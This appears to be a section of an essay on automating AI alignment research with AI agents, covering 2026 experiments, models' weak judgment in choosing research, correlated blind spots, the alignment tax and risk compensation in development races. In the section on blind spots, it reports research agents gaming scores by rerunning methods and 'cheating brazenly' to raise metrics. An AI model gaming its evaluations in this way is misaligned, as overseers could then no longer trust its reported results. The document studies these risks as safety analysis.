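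### AI systems as alignment researchers

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and planned to do so largely by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Because the promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, the team's share of the total would also shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If a company's computing power quadruples every year, a fifth of today's supply is only about 0.3% of the total three years later.

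The plan is still the main hope of many people in the field. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that alignment research may take a huge amount of difficult work, while human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI systems could safely do it as well as the best human experts, they could achieve at least what people would have achieved alone, and much faster. Christiano also expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that at least one company has more or less reached that point.

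*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a test of AI agents on ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. It then saw the score, shared the result with the other agents, and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy good behavior from a stronger model.

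The agents reduced all ten failures. The best method for each also did better than the untrained model on a separate test the agents didn't know about. Twenty-eight researchers, who had each published on one of the failures, spent up to eight hours developing their own ideas, which covered seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

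The comparison makes the agents look better than they are. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' winning scores was the highest of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so the same money buys nearly 40 times as many agent hours. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea also didn't improve their results.

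In a second test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This is closer to the job that matters, which is using current models to help align future ones. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's version scored 65% on a broad test of behavior, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

These results suggest that more researchers would help a lot with failures that people can measure, and that machines can do this research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, since the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Their agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. If most of the remaining work is like this, W is large,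 S is small, and the majority can solve alignment by spending more.

### Choosing what to work on

AI systems are much worse at judging which alignment research is worth doing. Baig and colleagues turned their researchers' scores into a test of 92 pairs of proposals, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Human researchers agreed with the preferred answers about 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. With so few pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

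The study's design may explain part of the gap between people and models. The human researchers had discussed their answers with a colleague, and a reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But the models that scored near chance in August included Claude Opus 5, which was then among the most capable for general work, so this kind of judgment does not seem to come automatically with greater capability.

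Models do very well when someone else has chosen the problem and there is a score to improve. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed and interpreted the experiments, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Its true advantage in computing power could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times, but this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar unevenness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

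This pattern favors the racers. Capability research has many scores that are quick to compute, while the hardest alignment questions have none. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. The agents would need far longer to study a failure that appears only after a model has worked on its own for days, and they can't work at all on a failure that nobody can yet measure.

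AI researchers could also shorten serial work, because they think faster than people, but they can't speed up an experiment that takes a fixed time. Suppose two of the three serial years are thinking and one is waiting for results. Researchers who think ten times as fast finish in 1.2 years, before the holdouts, who need 2.5. But if the same AI systems triple the holdouts' speed, the holdouts finish in ten months, and alignment is late again. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that limits on parallel work may hold back AI researchers in general. If those limits slow capability research more than alignment research, they help the careful majority.

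### When the researchers share a blind spot

People would also have to trust the results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince developers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AI agents doing the research is trying to deceive them. The agents have the same training and data, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies of a model each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10 million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least one in 20. A developer who treated the studies as independent would be far too confident.

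Human researchers also share blind spots, but a developer that relies on one model for most of its research has less varied thinking to draw on. Using models from several companies would help, unless the companies trained them on similar data in similar ways.

Some agents also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases the agent had run the same method again in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. They caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at the organization Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read through them often formed wrong impressions. The models sometimes cheated brazenly when told to raise a score, and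 the researchers found it hard to predict when.

Reading and checking all this takes people time. Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings a month, and a person needs a day to check each one properly. Twenty-five people working 20 days a month could check only half of them. Spending more on agents would only add to the backlog, unless people could safely leave some of the checking to other agents.

### What an extra year or two would buy

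Amodei claims that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Under the formula, he is right if the serial work ends slightly after the holdouts' deadline. If S is 3 years, one more year is enough to solve alignment in time, given enough researchers, but if S is Soares's figure of 25 years, two more years make almost no difference.

Nobody knows S, so suppose it is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years. W is still 200 and the holdouts still need 2.5 years. The table shows the chance of solving alignment in time.

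| | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| 1,000 researchers | 23% | 33% | 43% |
| Unlimited researchers | 25% | 35% | 45% |

The first tenfold increase in researchers raises the chance of solving alignment in time by 18 percentage points, nearly as much as two years of delay. After that, unlimited further spending adds only two more points, while each further year of delay still adds ten. So a majority that has spent little on alignment should start by spending more, and one that has already spent a lot should focus on gaining time.

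With 1,000 researchers, a two-year delay lowers the chance of failure from 77% to 57%. That is a large improvement, but whether it counts as greatly reducing the risk is a matter of judgment. Amodei's claim looks stronger if S is probably close to three years. If S were equally likely to be anything from two to four years, the same delay would lower the chance of failure from 85% to zero. The 2026 experiments show that agents can reduce a measurable failure within days, but they provide little evidence about how long people will need to find out which unmeasured failures matter, so they don't settle which range is right.

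The timing of the delay also matters because some experiments may need models close to the dangerous level, which researchers wouldn't have during an early pause. The last year before that level could be more useful to them than several earlier ones. Soares accepts that more people would work on alignment by then, but he doubts they would have many years left, because other projects would probably make the same discoveries or steal them, and excited developers would persuade themselves that it was safe to go on. An enforced pause near the dangerous level would answer much of this objection, but it would have to bind the holdouts too.

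### The price of using a solution

Even when a method exists, a holdout may decline to use it because of the alignment tax. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the winning methods left most of the models' mathematical ability and general knowledge intact, but scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error. But if the methods had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. Some of the experiments used the same starting model, so the results weren't fully independent, but the methods probably did make the models worse at following precise instructions.

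Whether a holdout would accept a tax depends on how risky it believes its own system is. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer valued its own safe success at 1, its rival's at 0.4 and a disaster at 0. Suppose the holdout and a perfectly safe rival are equally likely to win. A new method would remove all the risk from the holdout's system but slow it down, cutting its chance of winning from 50% to 40%. The holdout's expected payoff is 0.64 with the method and 0.7 minus half of the risk without it, so it adopts the method only if it believes its system has more than a 12% chance of causing a disaster.

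If the method lowered the holdout's chance of winning by only one percentage point, the holdout would adopt it at any perceived risk above 1.2%. A developer that puts the risk at 5% would accept a loss of about four points, and one that puts it at 0.1% would accept less than a tenth of a point. The least worried developers are the most likely to hold out, and they will also give up the least for safety. A method that suits Anthropic may therefore lower the chance of winning by much more than the developer that most needs it would accept.

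Money could help here even if it can't speed up the discovery. Once a method exists, engineers can divide up the work of making it cheaper, testing it on different kinds of models and writing software anyone can install. The majority could also offer a holdout free computing power to cover the alignment tax, though it would need to check that the holdout didn't use that power to go faster. A law requiring the method would remove the choice wherever a government could enforce it.

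Some alignment methods pay for themselves. Customers notice whether a model understands their requests, so training it to follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. Every major developer uses this training, and its alignment tax is negative. But customers can't see whether a model would try to take control in a situation that has never come up, so they may never pay for the kind of alignment that prevents disaster.

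Christiano suggests that aligned systems could also make the world safer even if some developers did not adopt the method. They could speed up further alignment research, show skeptics convincing evidence of the danger, and take up resources that an unaligned system might otherwise use to grow. For instance, they might find and repair the security holes through which an escaped system would spread. They would help most if they were at least as capable as the holdout's system, which again depends on the tax.

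### How a better method can raise the risk

Even if every developer adopts a better safety method, they may cancel out the added safety by going faster, as a driver with better brakes might. Economists call this risk compensation. The political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors found in a model of AI competition that better safety methods can lead competitors to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research can also fail to end a race, but it at least makes the race less dangerous. In the following example, faster safety research makes the outcome worse.

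Suppose two developers can each go carefully or fast. If both choose the same speed, each wins half the time. If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time. The payoffs are again 1 for a developer's own safe success, 0.4 for its rival's and 0 for a disaster. At first, the winner's system causes a disaster 10% of the time if the winner was careful and 60% of the time if it went fast. Going fast is so dangerous that each developer does better by going carefully, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go carefully, each has an expected payoff of 0.63, and the risk of disaster is 10%.

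Now suppose someone discovers a method that removes two thirds of the risk at either speed. Going fast then carries only a 20% risk. If its rival is careful, a developer can raise its payoff from about 0.68 to 0.72 by going fast. It also does better by going fast if its rival does, so both go fast.

| Share of the risk that the method removes | Risk if careful | Risk if fast | What both developers do | Actual risk |
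|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | Go carefully | 10% |
| Two thirds | 3.3% | 20% | Go fast | 20% |
| Nine tenths | 1% | 6% | Go fast | 6% |

The discovery doubles the risk and lowers each developer's payoff from 0.63 to 0.56. In this example, any method that removes between about 57% and 83% of the risk does harm. Methods that remove more than that, such as 90%, lower the actual risk even though the developers still go fast. Partial progress in alignment could therefore be more dangerous than no progress or a great deal of it, though with other payoffs the harmful range might be narrower or disappear.

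Real developers probably respond to better safety methods in a similar way, to some extent. The new barriers between OpenAI's models and the internet presumably made each training run safer, but OpenAI also did more runs than if it had stayed paused. A company can reasonably say that safety work is meant to allow this. Whether the total risk falls depends on how much the company speeds up, which its competitors influence. In the example, if an enforceable rule had kept both developers at the careful speed, the method that removes two thirds of the risk would have lowered it from 10% to 3.3%.
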